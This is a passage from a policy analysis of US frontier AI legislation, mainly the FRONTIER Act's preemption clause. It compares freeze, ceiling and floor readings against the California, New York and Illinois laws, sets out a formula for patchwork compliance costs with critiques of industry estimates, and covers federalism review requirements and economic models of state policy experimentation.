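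The standard for verification counts precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles cost-benefit analysis, but it does not require a developer to add every safeguard whose benefits exceed its cost. For example, a model with $50 billion in expected benefits and $10 billion in expected catastrophic harm would pass without a $100 million safeguard that would halve the expected harm, even though adding it would bring a net gain of $4.9 billion. An analyst following Circular A-4 would compare the model with and without the safeguard and recommend adding it.

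The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days unless renewed. No federal official could restrict a model on that ground by any other means, so an improvised order like the one against Fable 5 would be unlawful if it were based on such a risk.

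### Whether Section 9 displaces existing laws

Under Section 9 of the bill, no state may "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The bill does not define "new", so a court could read the section either as a freeze, which blocks only future state obligations, or as a ceiling, which blocks any state obligations that go beyond the federal ones.

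If "new" means later than the federal act, the bill would freeze state rules. California could continue to enforce SB 53, but it could not widen incident reporting or require independent testing, as the governor's office proposed in November. New York's regulator would lose most of its power to add reporting duties. The Illinois audit requirement would be a difficult case because the legislature has already enacted it, but companies don't have to comply with it until 2028.

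"New" could instead mean additional to the federal duties. A state could then enforce a requirement that matched the federal one, but nothing stricter. Most of the Illinois audit requirement would probably remain enforceable, since the federal audit provision closely resembles it.

"New" could also mean any duty that a state creates specifically for AI developers, rather than one that comes from general law. On that reading, most of what the three frontier laws require would be displaced at once.

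The ordinary meaning of the word favors a freeze, and on the last reading Congress could delete the word without changing the result. But a ban on *enforcing* laws, as well as adopting them, most naturally covers existing laws, though it could also cover a law that a state passed later in defiance of the act. The states cannot count on a presumption in favor of state law to settle the question, because the Supreme Court said in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) that it applies none when Congress has written an express preemption clause.

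The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes Section 9 as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples. *Congress moves at tech pace* takes this to mean that the bill would displace all three, which is probably what the sponsors want. But the bill's text is less clear about this, and the summary is not law, so a judge who gives priority to the text could reasonably leave SB 53 in force.

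The text alone doesn't establish whether the bill is a freeze or a ceiling, so an analyst should estimate its effects both ways. Congress could resolve this by specifying whether the bill covers existing obligations. A clause covering obligations "first imposed after enactment" would make it a freeze, and one covering obligations "whenever enacted" would make it a ceiling.

### Gaps under a ceiling

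If Section 9 is a ceiling, it would displace state duties as soon as the president signed the bill, because the section has no starting date. Large developers would not owe a federal framework or audit until a year later, and the federal channel for incident reports could take 180 days to open. Very large developers would have a year from the first license to hire a verification organisation, so that duty might not bind anyone until about 18 months after enactment. California could no longer enforce the frameworks that companies publish now. Most companies would probably leave them in place, but for a full year no government could penalise a company under a frontier law for breaking one. A clause keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins would close this gap.

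A ceiling would permanently free some companies from having to provide a safety framework. A developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI spending over three years is large under the state laws but not under the federal bill, so it would no longer owe the framework that California requires today.

Section 9 also protects far more companies than the rest of the bill regulates, because it covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. Suppose engineers learn to build dangerous models with a tenth of today's computing power. Those models would fall below the federal threshold, which the under secretary could not lower because the bill allows only increases. States could not make the developers of those models disclose catastrophic risks or report incidents. Section 9's ceiling would then act as a moratorium with no federal duties and no end date, since the bill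 drops the June draft's three-year limit.

The ceiling otherwise displaces surprisingly little state law. State whistleblower rules fall outside all three areas, so California's and Illinois's should survive. States could still apply general laws, probably including most product liability law, although the bill would shield licensed verification organisations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The ownership filings in New York and Illinois might survive too, alongside a federal registration requiring almost the same information. But a company could argue that such a filing is a "registration" covered by Section 9.

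The most consequential omission is the power to stop a model. The three areas all concern disclosing information or letting outsiders check it, so they don't cover a state order to shut down a dangerous model or a state-written safety standard. As written, the text would bar Ohio from requiring one more incident report but might let California shut down a model for the whole country, though a court might find that such an order conflicts with the federal emergency power. The spillover test supports the opposite result, because a shutdown affects people in other states far more than a report does.

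### Keeping state laws and accepting one filing

Congress could deal with much of the duplication without Section 9. The three states already have clauses that let them accept compliance with federal rules, and the FRONTIER Act comes much closer than the June draft to meeting their conditions. Illinois has the strictest conditions, but the U.S. House bill has the same 72-hour deadline as the Illinois law, a very similar definition of catastrophic risk and a yearly independent audit.

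Illinois's agency would still have to make the designation, and might refuse because the revenue and spending thresholds differ. If it made the designation, a developer could satisfy most of Illinois's law by complying with the federal one. New York's and California's clauses cover only incident reports, but a company could write one safety framework to satisfy every government.

This option leaves the states in control. If Illinois later decided that federal audits had become too lenient, its agency could stop accepting them. Developers would value this option less than a ceiling, since they could not be sure that the federal filing would still be enough the next year. It would give Illinois residents some protection against weak federal enforcement.

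### What supporters and critics want

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors give two main reasons for a single standard. In the release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Trahan argued that developers need a clear national rule to build on, and Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, preferred uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork". Only three states have frontier laws, so that patchwork is a possible future. Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia made a more political case. He called the bill imperfect but said that Congress needs one that can pass, with more to follow.

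Narrowing the preemption won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, according to a release carried by Capitol Releases. Bullock, who had said that the June draft should not pass, called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws, according to another release there. Americans for Responsible Innovation, also an advocacy group, was more reserved and titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

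State officials have asked for different things. Governor Pritzker wanted Congress to pass a law similar to Illinois's, a request compatible with a floor or with accepted filings. California's governor has proposed going well beyond the FRONTIER Act in some respects, and would lose part of that program under a freeze or a ceiling.

By November, support in the House was moving towards a federal floor. Trahan reportedly came to support one that month, which would mean giving up the part of her own bill that limits the states. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released the outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,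 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" and said that states should be able to protect their communities more strongly. Maloy wanted Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards, even though the White House had pressed Utah's legislature to drop a frontier bill earlier in the year. So the choice between a floor and a ceiling does not follow party lines.

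A federal floor would not remove any of the existing cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws. Companies would have to report to one more government unless states accepted the federal filing. The benefits would come from covering developers that state laws miss, using federal powers that states lack, and keeping a minimum in place if California or New York weakened its law. That last benefit is larger in the baseline where state laws no longer apply and close to zero in the one where they become stricter.

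As of early December 2026, none of these proposals is law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's September record, *US HB9925* (2026), shows no further action. The SAFE AI Act was still an outline in November, and Beyer was asking experts for comments on the forthcoming text. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again in the next one.

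### What an agency must add when its rule displaces state law

An agency whose rule would affect state law should follow Executive Order 13132, the federalism order President Clinton signed in 1999, as well as Circular A-4. Under the order, agencies should read a federal statute as displacing state law only if it has an express preemption clause, if other clear evidence shows that Congress intended to displace state law, or if state and federal authority conflict. Even then, they should displace no more state law than the statute's purpose requires.

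Before issuing a rule that preempts state law, an agency should consult state and local officials early in its work. It then publishes a federalism summary impact statement with the final rule, describing the consultation, the officials' concerns, its reasons for going ahead and how far it has met those concerns. It also gives OMB any written comments from the officials.

For frontier AI, the consultation could give the agency evidence it would otherwise lack. California's Office of Emergency Services knows how many incidents developers have reported and whether the reports were useful. It could share at least summary figures before its first public report.

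An agency might try to avoid the statement by arguing that Congress, not the rule, had displaced state law. That argument would be plausible for the FRONTIER Act if Section 9 clearly removed the three laws. But the meaning of "new" remains open, so an agency whose rule treated SB 53 as displaced would be deciding a question that Congress had left unclear. The order's preference for narrow preemption would then favor reading Section 9 as a freeze. However, nobody can enforce the order in court, and judges would interpret the statute for themselves.

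Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, an agency must prepare a written statement if its rule may make state, local and tribal governments together, or the private sector, spend $100 million or more in a year. Adjusted for inflation, that threshold is now roughly $190 million. The agency must estimate the rule's costs and benefits, consider a reasonable number of alternatives and generally choose the least costly, most cost-effective or least burdensome one that achieves the rule's aim.

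A frontier AI rule might never reach that amount. If it covered eight companies, each would have to spend about $24 million a year for the total to reach it. The agency can also leave out costs that come directly from requirements in the statute. Under Clark's instructions, a Circular A-4 analysis should include those costs, so its total could be much higher for the same rule.

Both requirements still apply. The 1995 act remains in force, and Clark's 2025 instructions still call for a federalism analysis, where one is due, in the package an agency sends to OIRA. Both would apply fully to the Commerce Department, but the order only encourages independent agencies such as the FTC and the FCC to follow its terms, and the act's rules for agencies exclude them.

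All this would be hard to fit into the FRONTIER Act's 180 days. If OIRA took its full 90 days to review the proposed rule and another 90 to review the final one, the under secretary would have no time left to consult the states, write the rules or read public comments. Congress could allow more time, but if it had already displaced the state laws, doing so would also lengthen the period without enforceable duties.

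The 1995 act, unlike Circular A-4, also applies to Congress. When a committee approves a bill, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of its mandates, and it treats the preemption of state law as a mandate on the states. A state's costs include revenue it may no longer raise, such as the fees that New York and Illinois charge developers. Those fees only cover the cost of running the laws, so CBO would probably report a very small figure. The estimate would not include the safety that a state's residents lose when its law is preempted, so a low figure would not be evidence that preemption does little harm.

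## Measuring the cost of complying with several state laws

Supporters of a federal ceiling argue that it would spare developers the cost of following a different law in each state. To estimate that saving, an analyst has to separate the cost of the differences between state laws from the cost of what the laws require.

### The formula

Suppose n states have frontier laws. A developer's total cost of complying is:

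T = S + (A₂ + A₃ + … + Aₙ) + U

- S is the cost of the duties that all the states share. The developer does this work once, at the strictest level any state sets, and files it in one state.
- Each A is the cost of adapting that work for one further state and filing it there.
- U is the cost of duties that only some states impose, such as the Illinois audit.

One national law that imposed all the same duties at the strictest level would cost S + U. Subtracting that from T leaves the patchwork cost, P = A₂ + A₃ + … + Aₙ.

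Now suppose Congress replaces the state laws with a weaker federal law that costs L. Developers save T − L, which consists of the patchwork cost P and a stringency saving of S + U − L. But the country loses whatever protection the dropped duties gave. If that protection was worth B, the net gain is:

P + (S + U − L) − B

In an invented example, a developer spends $4 million a year on the shared duties, $1 million on the audit, and $200,000 on each of two further states' laws, for a total of $5.4 million. An equally strict national law would cost $5 million, so the patchwork cost is $400,000. If Congress instead replaces the state laws with a national law that keeps the shared duties but drops the audit, the developer saves $1.4 million, of which $1 million is a stringency saving. If the audit was preventing $1.5 million in expected harm a year, the country ends up $100,000 a year worse off.

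Only future costs count, because a developer that has already paid lawyers to study SB 53 won't get that money back if Congress preempts the law.

The subtraction is harder in many other industries, because a state duty may apply only to business done in that state. If Colorado alone regulates hiring software, only employers hiring in Colorado pay. An equally strict national law would make employers everywhere pay, and could easily cost more than a patchwork of strict and weak state laws. This complication mostly doesn't arise for frontier developers, because a safety framework or an audit covers the whole company and so costs about the same whether Illinois or the federal government requires it.

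### What each further state adds

When a state passes a law, a developer's lawyers have to compare it with what the company already does. The three state frontier laws share so much wording that this should cost little. A federal law could take more work. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws require catastrophic harm to come from a single incident, while the June draft of the Great American AI Act does not. A developer might then have to consider, for federal purposes only, whether a thousand small cyberattacks could add up to $1 billion in damage.

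A large developer on the default schedules sends each of the three states four summaries of internal risk a year, twelve in all. It also files ownership details every year in Illinois and every other year in New York. An equally strict national law would require four summaries and one ownership filing a year. Complying with the three state laws instead therefore adds eight summaries a year, one ownership filing every two years, and at least two extra copies of each incident report.

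Each state also needs staff to read what companies send. New York and Illinois recover their costs from developers, but the duplicated work is a cost to the country no matter who pays for it. If two additional offices each cost $1 million a year to run, they add $2 million a year to the cost of the patchwork.

Different state deadlines add very little to compliance costs, since a developer can meet the shortest one everywhere. Having several deadlines does make it easier to miss one. The resulting fine would be a cost to the company, but under Circular A-4 it is a transfer to the state, not a cost to the country.

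Audits could become a much larger cost. Only Illinois requires one now, so developers don't have to duplicate any. If Michigan passed its audit bill and required its own auditor or standards, developers would pay for a second audit of the same framework, and that fee would count as a patchwork cost. A federal law could also lead to duplicate audits. The June draft requires an outside assessment every six months, so a large developer could face three outside reviews a year unless Illinois accepted the federal ones.

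The costliest situation would be a true conflict, in which a company could obey one state's law only by breaking another's. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), from a trade group for technology companies, warns that AI developers may have to choose which state to obey and which to leave. It names no pair of laws that would force this choice, and no two of the three frontier laws conflict in this way. A conflict could still arise later, for example if one state required developers to publish the full results of bioweapons tests and another banned publishing them as too dangerous.

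Uncertainty about future laws also has a cost, even if no new law passes. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that some state will require a new kind of test. Building the test in during development would cost $1 million, and adding it afterwards would cost $3 million. Waiting is slightly cheaper, with an expected cost of $900,000. If the developer knew in advance whether a state would require the test, it would spend the $1 million only when necessary, and its expected cost would be $300,000. The uncertainty therefore adds $600,000 to the developer's expected cost.

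A federal ceiling would remove only part of that cost. Congress can amend its own laws, and a developer relying on the FRONTIER Act would still have to wait for a court to decide what "new substantive obligations" means.

### Why the strictest rule limits the total

As long as no two state laws conflict, a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest version of each duty everywhere. It then pays for one demanding compliance program and some extra filings. It would run separate programs only if that were cheaper, so its total cost can't rise far above that of one equally demanding national law. If a tenth state passes a similar law, the company has to submit another set of filings but can reuse its existing safety framework.

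The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants Congress to end the patchwork of state laws. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) say that companies operating nationwide are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". If so, the weaker laws add little except paperwork, and most of the compliance cost comes from the strictest duties.

If one of those duties does more harm than good, its spillover into other states can still be a reason for federal action. But an analyst should weigh that cost against the duty's benefits instead of adding it to the patchwork cost.

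### What the privacy estimates measured

The best-known figure for the cost of a patchwork of state laws comes from privacy law. *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) is a press release from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors preemption. According to its headline, fifty state laws could cost $1 trillion more than a single federal law.

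*The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, by the think tank ITIF, counts how many of 15 privacy restrictions each state passed between 2003 and 2021. It adds a fraction of the restrictions in other states to each state's score, giving more weight to states with large consumer and advertising industries. It then adjusts for how much each industry spends on software per worker and compares the result with industry earnings. Each additional restriction was associated with a fall of about 0.39% in earnings.

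California's main privacy law added ten restrictions, so ITIF put its cost within California at 3.9% of $1.19 trillion, or about $46 billion a year. For the national figure, it assumed all fifty states would pass laws within 15 years, with ten, four or two restrictions each. The estimated yearly cost rises from $209 billion in year five to $239 billion in year fifteen. Of this, $98 billion to $112 billion is what states' laws cost businesses in other states. Ten years of these out-of-state costs add up to the $1 trillion in the headline.

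Out-of-state cost is different from patchwork cost. Suppose a Texas retailer builds a system to delete its California customers' data. ITIF counts the cost as out-of-state, but the retailer would have to build the same system under a federal law with a right to deletion. ITIF would have had to subtract the cost of an equally strict federal law from its $1 trillion estimate to find the extra cost of the patchwork.

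ITIF's state-by-state results are detailed enough to attempt an estimate of what a single national law would cost. In ITIF's model, cost is proportional to the number of restrictions, so the cost within Texas, $5.3 billion with two restrictions, would be about $26.5 billion with ten. The same calculation for every state gives roughly $310 billion a year for a national law as strict as California's, about $70 billion more than the fifty-state patchwork. On ITIF's figures, the patchwork cost is negative relative to that law, because most states in the scenario have weak laws. A milder national law with four restrictions would cost about $124 billion, which is $115 billion less than the patchwork, but part of that difference comes from weakening the laws of California, Colorado and Virginia.

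The underlying estimate is also shaky. ITIF controlled for the year, the industry and the size of each state's economy, but other differences between states could explain some of the fall in earnings. And the score rises whenever another state adopts a restriction, even if companies can reuse work they have already done.

Engine's *The newest attempt at a federal privacy framework* contains a figure much closer to A in the formula. Engine, which lobbies for startups, found in 2023 that startups were spending $100,000 to $300,000 or more on privacy compliance. Each additional state added $15,000 to $60,000 or more, roughly 15% to 20% of that initial cost. Ten more states would add $150,000 to $600,000, so a startup could pay more for the additional states than for its original program.

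This is good evidence that a patchwork can hurt small companies. The figures may be high, because they come from startups that want relief and probably include some new duties as well as repeated ones. But the main duties in the frontier laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Even Fortune's commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) calls the patchwork "a manageable cost of doing business" for large incumbents.

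California has published official estimates for its newer privacy rules on risk assessments, automated decisions and cybersecurity audits. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, an analysis for the American Enterprise Institute, sets them out:

| Rule | First-year cost | Later cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million | No estimate |
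| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $308 million to $615 million |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | $31 million to $62 million |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | $125 million to $250 million |

The state's economists estimated costs from hours and wages. They assumed a company's first risk assessment would take 120 hours at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. They assumed 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time for automated decisions. They did not know how many of the 52,326 covered businesses would have to do the work, so they averaged the results for a quarter, half and all of them.

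Rinehart objects to the averaging and to the low wages, since many companies would hire consultants. His own ten-year totals are hard to follow. He gets $4 billion to $7 billion for risk assessments from the official figures, but $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each of the next nine add up to at most $765 million before discounting.

Whichever total is right, it measures the cost of one state's rules and includes none of the added cost of complying with different rules in several states. Few of the companies that pay it build frontier models. Crenshaw and Richards suggest that California's rules also affect the 29.2 million small businesses outside the state, including local coffee shops. That is more than 500 times the 52,326 businesses that California's economists counted as covered.

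### Estimates for state AI laws

Crenshaw and Richards also give the Chamber's estimate for AI, a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. The estimate starts from a Common Sense Institute study, which projected that Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would reduce productivity in the state by 1%. The Chamber applied the same fall to the whole country, using a commercial economic model.

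The calculation assumes an identical law in every state, so it estimates the cost of one strict national rule and excludes the added cost of complying with laws that differ between states. If Congress had copied Colorado's act into federal law, the Chamber's method would have produced the same loss. The act did not cover frontier AI, and Colorado has since replaced it.

CCIA estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue. To get that number, CCIA took Penn Wharton's forecast that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035, added the whole increase to official projections, and multiplied the increase by 17.3%, the government's usual share of GDP. In effect, CCIA credits preemption with everything AI adds to the economy over ten years. If state laws delayed a tenth of that growth, the same method would give $56 billion.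 Tax revenue is also a transfer under Circular A-4, so even the smaller sum would not count as a benefit.

The other $39 billion comes from cheaper federal contracts. CCIA assumes that preemption would increase AI use among contractors by 20%, and according to the group's own research, AI raises the productivity of workers who use it by 15%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of spending. Nearly all of the result depends on the 20% assumption, which no evidence supports.

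CCIA counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, in a list last updated on July 10. The count excludes all three frontier laws, which came later. Counts like this also include many laws that impose no requirements on AI companies. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reports that only 33 of 276 state AI laws enacted between 2023 and 2025 contained rules specifically for developers or deployers, and those 33 came from 12 states.

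Another figure often cited in this debate comes from an EU-funded study in which compliance made up about 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group, uses it to argue against differing state laws. But the 17% is the cost of being regulated at all, so a developer would also pay it under a single national law as strict as the one in the study.

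### A range for frontier developers

A more relevant estimate comes from a reporting rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024. Companies with the most advanced models or computing clusters would have had to report to BIS every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. According to Rinehart, BIS expected the work to take a total of 5,000 hours a year for between zero and 15 companies. That is about 333 hours per company if 15 had to report, or 1,000 if only five did.

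Industry groups told BIS that the figure was much too low. The chief executive of Pundi X, a payments company, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Pundi X is not a frontier developer, so this is an outsider's guess. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the first-year hours as a compliance officer would. The answers were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. He calls such estimates "heroic", and they are better evidence of how widely guesses vary than of what any company would spend.

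These numbers give a rough range for A if we assume that each additional state costs a developer as much as a complete BIS reporting program. The low estimate is 333 hours at $100.61 an hour, the wage California's economists used for lawyers, and the high estimate is $815,500. The last row uses nine frontier laws, the number states might have by the end of 2029 if they keep legislating.

| Patchwork cost per year | Low | High |
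|---|---|---|
| One further state, one developer | $33,500 | $815,500 |
| Three laws, one developer | $67,000 | $1.6 million |
| Three laws, eight developers | $540,000 | $13 million |
| Nine laws, eight developers | $2.1 million | $52 million |

The high column is probably too high for today's laws because it assumes that a developer starts from scratch in every state, although most filings in New York and Illinois can reuse what the company wrote for California. As a rough check, if each further state adds 15% to 20%, as in Engine's ratio, a cost of $815,500 implies that the shared duties cost a developer about $4 million to $5.4 million a year. A company with a sizable safety and legal staff could plausibly spend that much, but it would be a lot for preparing documents that it partly published before any law required them.

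The table omits some costs, including those of the state offices and of uncertainty about future laws. Delay is the omitted cost most likely to matter. If differences between state laws delayed a model earning $1 billion a year in profit by one week, the developer would lose about $19 million, more than the high estimate for eight developers under three laws. Such a delay seems unlikely at present because none of the three laws makes a developer wait for a state's approval. It would become more likely if California required independent testing to its own standards, as the governor's office proposed in November, and another state required different tests.

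The table excludes audit fees because they belong to U. Prices from other fields are a weak guide to what a frontier audit would cost. ITIF cites $30,000 to $60,000 for a full audit under the federal health privacy law. California's estimate of $2.0 billion for cybersecurity audits works out to at least $38,000 for each business that needs one. A frontier audit would presumably cost far more, because the auditor has to understand how a company tests and secures its most advanced models. If each developer's audit cost $1 million a year, eight developers would pay $8 million a year in total. The stringency saving from dropping the audit could therefore be larger than all of developers' savings from ending the patchwork.

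### How USDA counted the loss of Vermont's law

The Department of Agriculture (USDA) has already counted the removal of a state law as a benefit, for its 2018 rule that makes food companies disclose bioengineered ingredients. Congress had ordered this national standard and displaced state labeling laws, including one Vermont had recently passed.

*National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (Federal Register, 2018) estimates that the standard would cost $91 million to $391 million a year at a 7% discount rate, compared with a baseline with no labeling rules. USDA expected no benefits to health or the environment, and it could not easily value the information for consumers. It found a clearer benefit in replacing Vermont's law, estimated at $70 million to $84 million a year, net of costs. Whether the rule imposed a large cost or produced a saving therefore depended on the baseline.

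USDA warned that the saving was uncertain because nobody knew how Vermont's law would have worked without the prospect of a national one. It also noted that the saving appeared under only some baselines. The summary in GAO's *Department of Agriculture, Agricultural Marketing Service* (2019) repeats the range but omits this second warning.

The saving probably came partly from no longer handling products for Vermont separately and partly from easier requirements. The national standard lets companies disclose with a symbol, a digital link or a text message, while dairy companies had complained that keeping records for Vermont was very burdensome. None of the saving could have come from differences among several state laws, because the comparison included only Vermont's. USDA did not need to separate the two sources because it expected no loss of safety from dropping Vermont's rules. For a frontier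 AI law, an agency would have to separate them and subtract the lost protection.

USDA was stricter about an outside consulting firm's estimate that avoiding twenty state labeling laws would save $97.3 billion over twenty years. The firm had used multipliers, which add the knock-on effects of compliance spending on other businesses. USDA rejected the method because it counts transfers as costs. When a food company pays for new labels, the payment is a transfer to the printer. Under Circular A-4, only the real resources used, such as the printer's labor and ink, count as costs. An agency that received a similar estimate for AI should apply the same test.

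The consultants' figures support the idea that the strictest rule limits the total cost. When they raised the number of state laws from 20 to 51, the saving grew by only a third, to $129.7 billion.

### Savings under Executive Order 14192

Executive Order 14192, which ordered the 2003 version of Circular A-4 reinstated, also gives agencies a regulatory budget. For each significant new rule that imposes costs, an agency must identify at least ten existing rules to repeal and must offset the new costs. Since fiscal year 2026, OMB has also capped the total cost each agency may add in a year. An agency could issue a frontier AI rule much more easily if the savings from displacing state laws counted towards this budget.

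*Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark 2025) does not directly address savings from displacing state laws, but its instructions suggest that they count. Agencies estimate costs using the methods in Circular A-4. For a rule under a new statute, they use the pre-statute baseline, in which the state laws are still in force. Any final action with a total cost below zero counts as deregulatory. A federal rule that cost developers $20 million a year but saved them $33 million a year in complying with state laws would have a cost of minus $13 million a year. It would need no offsets, and the agency could use it to offset other rules.

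USDA's rule is a precedent under an earlier version of this system, Executive Order 13771. The department counted the midpoint of its range, $77 million a year, as a saving and classed a new nationwide labeling requirement as deregulatory. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* describes the current definitions as related to the earlier ones. Clark's statement in the 2025 guidance that waivers of federal preemption fall under the order gives some support for the same treatment. If an agency may have to count a cost when it lets a state regulate, counting a saving when it stops one would be consistent. But OIRA decides such cases individually, so an agency should ask before relying on the credit.

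If Congress passed a moratorium and no agency wrote a rule, there would probably be no credit to claim for savings. Clark says that acts of Congress generally earn this credit when they overturn federal regulatory actions, and state laws are not federal regulatory actions.

How long the savings last also matters. OIRA treats rules as permanent unless an agency gives a specific reason to use another period, and it spreads temporary savings over all future years using a 7% discount rate. If preemption lasted three years and saved $13 million a year, the savings would be worth about $34 million today, which is equivalent to $2.4 million a year forever. An agency that ignored the end date would claim the full $13 million a year, more than five times as much.

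A rule on catastrophic risk may not qualify for the order's national security exemption. Clark limits the exemption to rules whose main direct benefit is security, and a binding rule must also be urgent enough to skip the usual public comment. The rules in the FRONTIER Act have a 180-day deadline, so an agency could issue them before finding any offsets, but it would generally have to find them afterwards.

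Unlike Circular A-4, the budget also ignores lost protection, because it counts costs but not benefits. If a federal rule displaced the Illinois audit and required nothing in its place, the agency could claim all $8 million in fees from the earlier example as a saving, without subtracting the harm from any accidents the audits would have prevented. Clark says that agencies must still weigh benefits as well as costs when they decide whether to issue a rule. A rule could therefore earn a credit in the regulatory budget and still fail the agency's cost-benefit test.

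## Valuing what states learn by trying different rules

Differences between state laws cost developers money, but they may also show which rules work. An analyst who counts only the cost will overstate what the country gains from a single national law.

### From an Oklahoma ice plant to the "testing ground"

The best-known argument for state experiments comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). In 1925 Oklahoma began treating ice-making as a public utility. Anyone who wanted to enter the business needed a license, which the state could refuse where a town already had enough ice. The Supreme Court struck the law down. Brandeis disagreed, writing that one brave state could "serve as a laboratory" for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

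Some business leaders wanted such licensing extended to other industries with too much capacity. Brandeis wrote that "nobody knows" whether they were right and warned that the remedy might be worse than the disease, but he saw that ignorance as a reason to allow a trial. He was arguing against judges who used the Constitution's due process clause to block economic laws, and he wanted "the States and the Nation" to be free to experiment. His dissent therefore doesn't address who should prevail when Congress and a state want to try different things.

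His remark about risk fits frontier AI poorly. Oklahoma's licenses mainly affected people who bought ice in Oklahoma, but a state order to shut down a model could affect users everywhere.

Circular A-4 contains a shorter version of the argument, describing the states as a "testing ground" for alternative policies. OMB's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, which answers common questions from agencies, links this benefit to "more localized problems". But New York can also learn from California about a danger that crosses state lines. An analyst should therefore check whether such learning is likely, even though an agency could read OMB's phrase as a reason to give state experiments little weight in these cases.

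For a state experiment to improve policy elsewhere, four things have to happen:

- States try different rules.
- Somebody can observe the results.
- Officials in other governments take the results into account.
- The better rule spreads.

If each of the four steps had an even chance of happening, given the steps before it, only one opportunity in sixteen would lead to a better rule elsewhere.

### Why states may wait for one another

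A state that tries a new policy bears the losses if it fails, while other states can copy it without having taken the risk if it succeeds. *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman 1980) began the formal study of how this affects politicians who want to stay in office, who have less reason to try a risky policy when another state might try it first.

Suppose two identical states are considering a new rule. A trial costs $35 million and has an even chance of success, and success is worth $100 million to each state that uses the rule. A state on its own would run the trial, because the expected benefit is $50 million. But if its neighbor is already running a trial, a second one helps only if the neighbor's fails and its own succeeds. The chance of that is one in four, so the second trial is worth $25 million to the state that pays for it, and the state waits. The second trial would have been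 worth $50 million to the two states together, $15 million more than its cost.

Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, compared regions that choose their own policies with a central government that must impose one policy everywhere. In his model, two regions choose between a familiar policy and an uncertain one over two periods. The central government counts the value of the lesson to both regions, while each region counts only its own. If the policy is likely to work equally well in both places, the central government experiments more. Adding regions widens this difference, since one trial then informs more people and each region has more neighbors whose trials it can wait for.

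Frontier AI looks like a case of this kind. A reporting deadline that works for officials in New York would probably work in Illinois too. But Strumpf also found that the states may do better when there are several policies to try. A state then learns more by testing something new than by repeating its neighbor's experiment, while the central government in his model can test only one policy at a time. Legislators have many options for frontier AI, including audits, licensed assessors, state-written standards and different reporting deadlines.

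States might also choose the wrong experiments. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) models states that choose both whether to experiment and which policy to try. Ideally, two states with different preferences would each test a policy closer to what the other wants, so that either could adopt the other's policy if it succeeded. In one version of the model, with even odds of success, each state should move a quarter of the way towards its neighbor's preferred policy.

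States left to themselves may choose policies their neighbors would dislike copying, so that the neighbors run their own trials. Two moderately similar states may even pass over the policies they like best and choose more distinct ones. Both would do better if they agreed to stop, but neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. When the states are very similar, this tactic would take them too far from the policies they prefer, so one experiments and the other waits.

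Callander and Harstad found that the prospect of a later national rule can improve state experimentation. If the central government will eventually impose one state's policy on everyone, each state wants that policy to be its own. This competition, which they call a policy tournament, gives states a reason to run a trial and to choose a policy their neighbors could accept. Callander told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that some federal guidance is "exactly what's needed to unleash the full power of laboratory innovation".

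The tournament encourages trials when most are likely to fail, because a state that doesn't run one may be forced to adopt a neighbor's failed policy. But it can discourage trials when most are likely to succeed, because even a successful state may have to give up its own policy.

New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, so there is no sign that states have made their frontier laws unattractive to one another. Virginia's decision to study independent assessors instead of licensing them fits the idea of waiting, though legislators may have had other reasons. The tournament is easier to recognise, since Newsom has offered California's rules as a national template and Pritzker asked Congress to pass something like the Illinois law.

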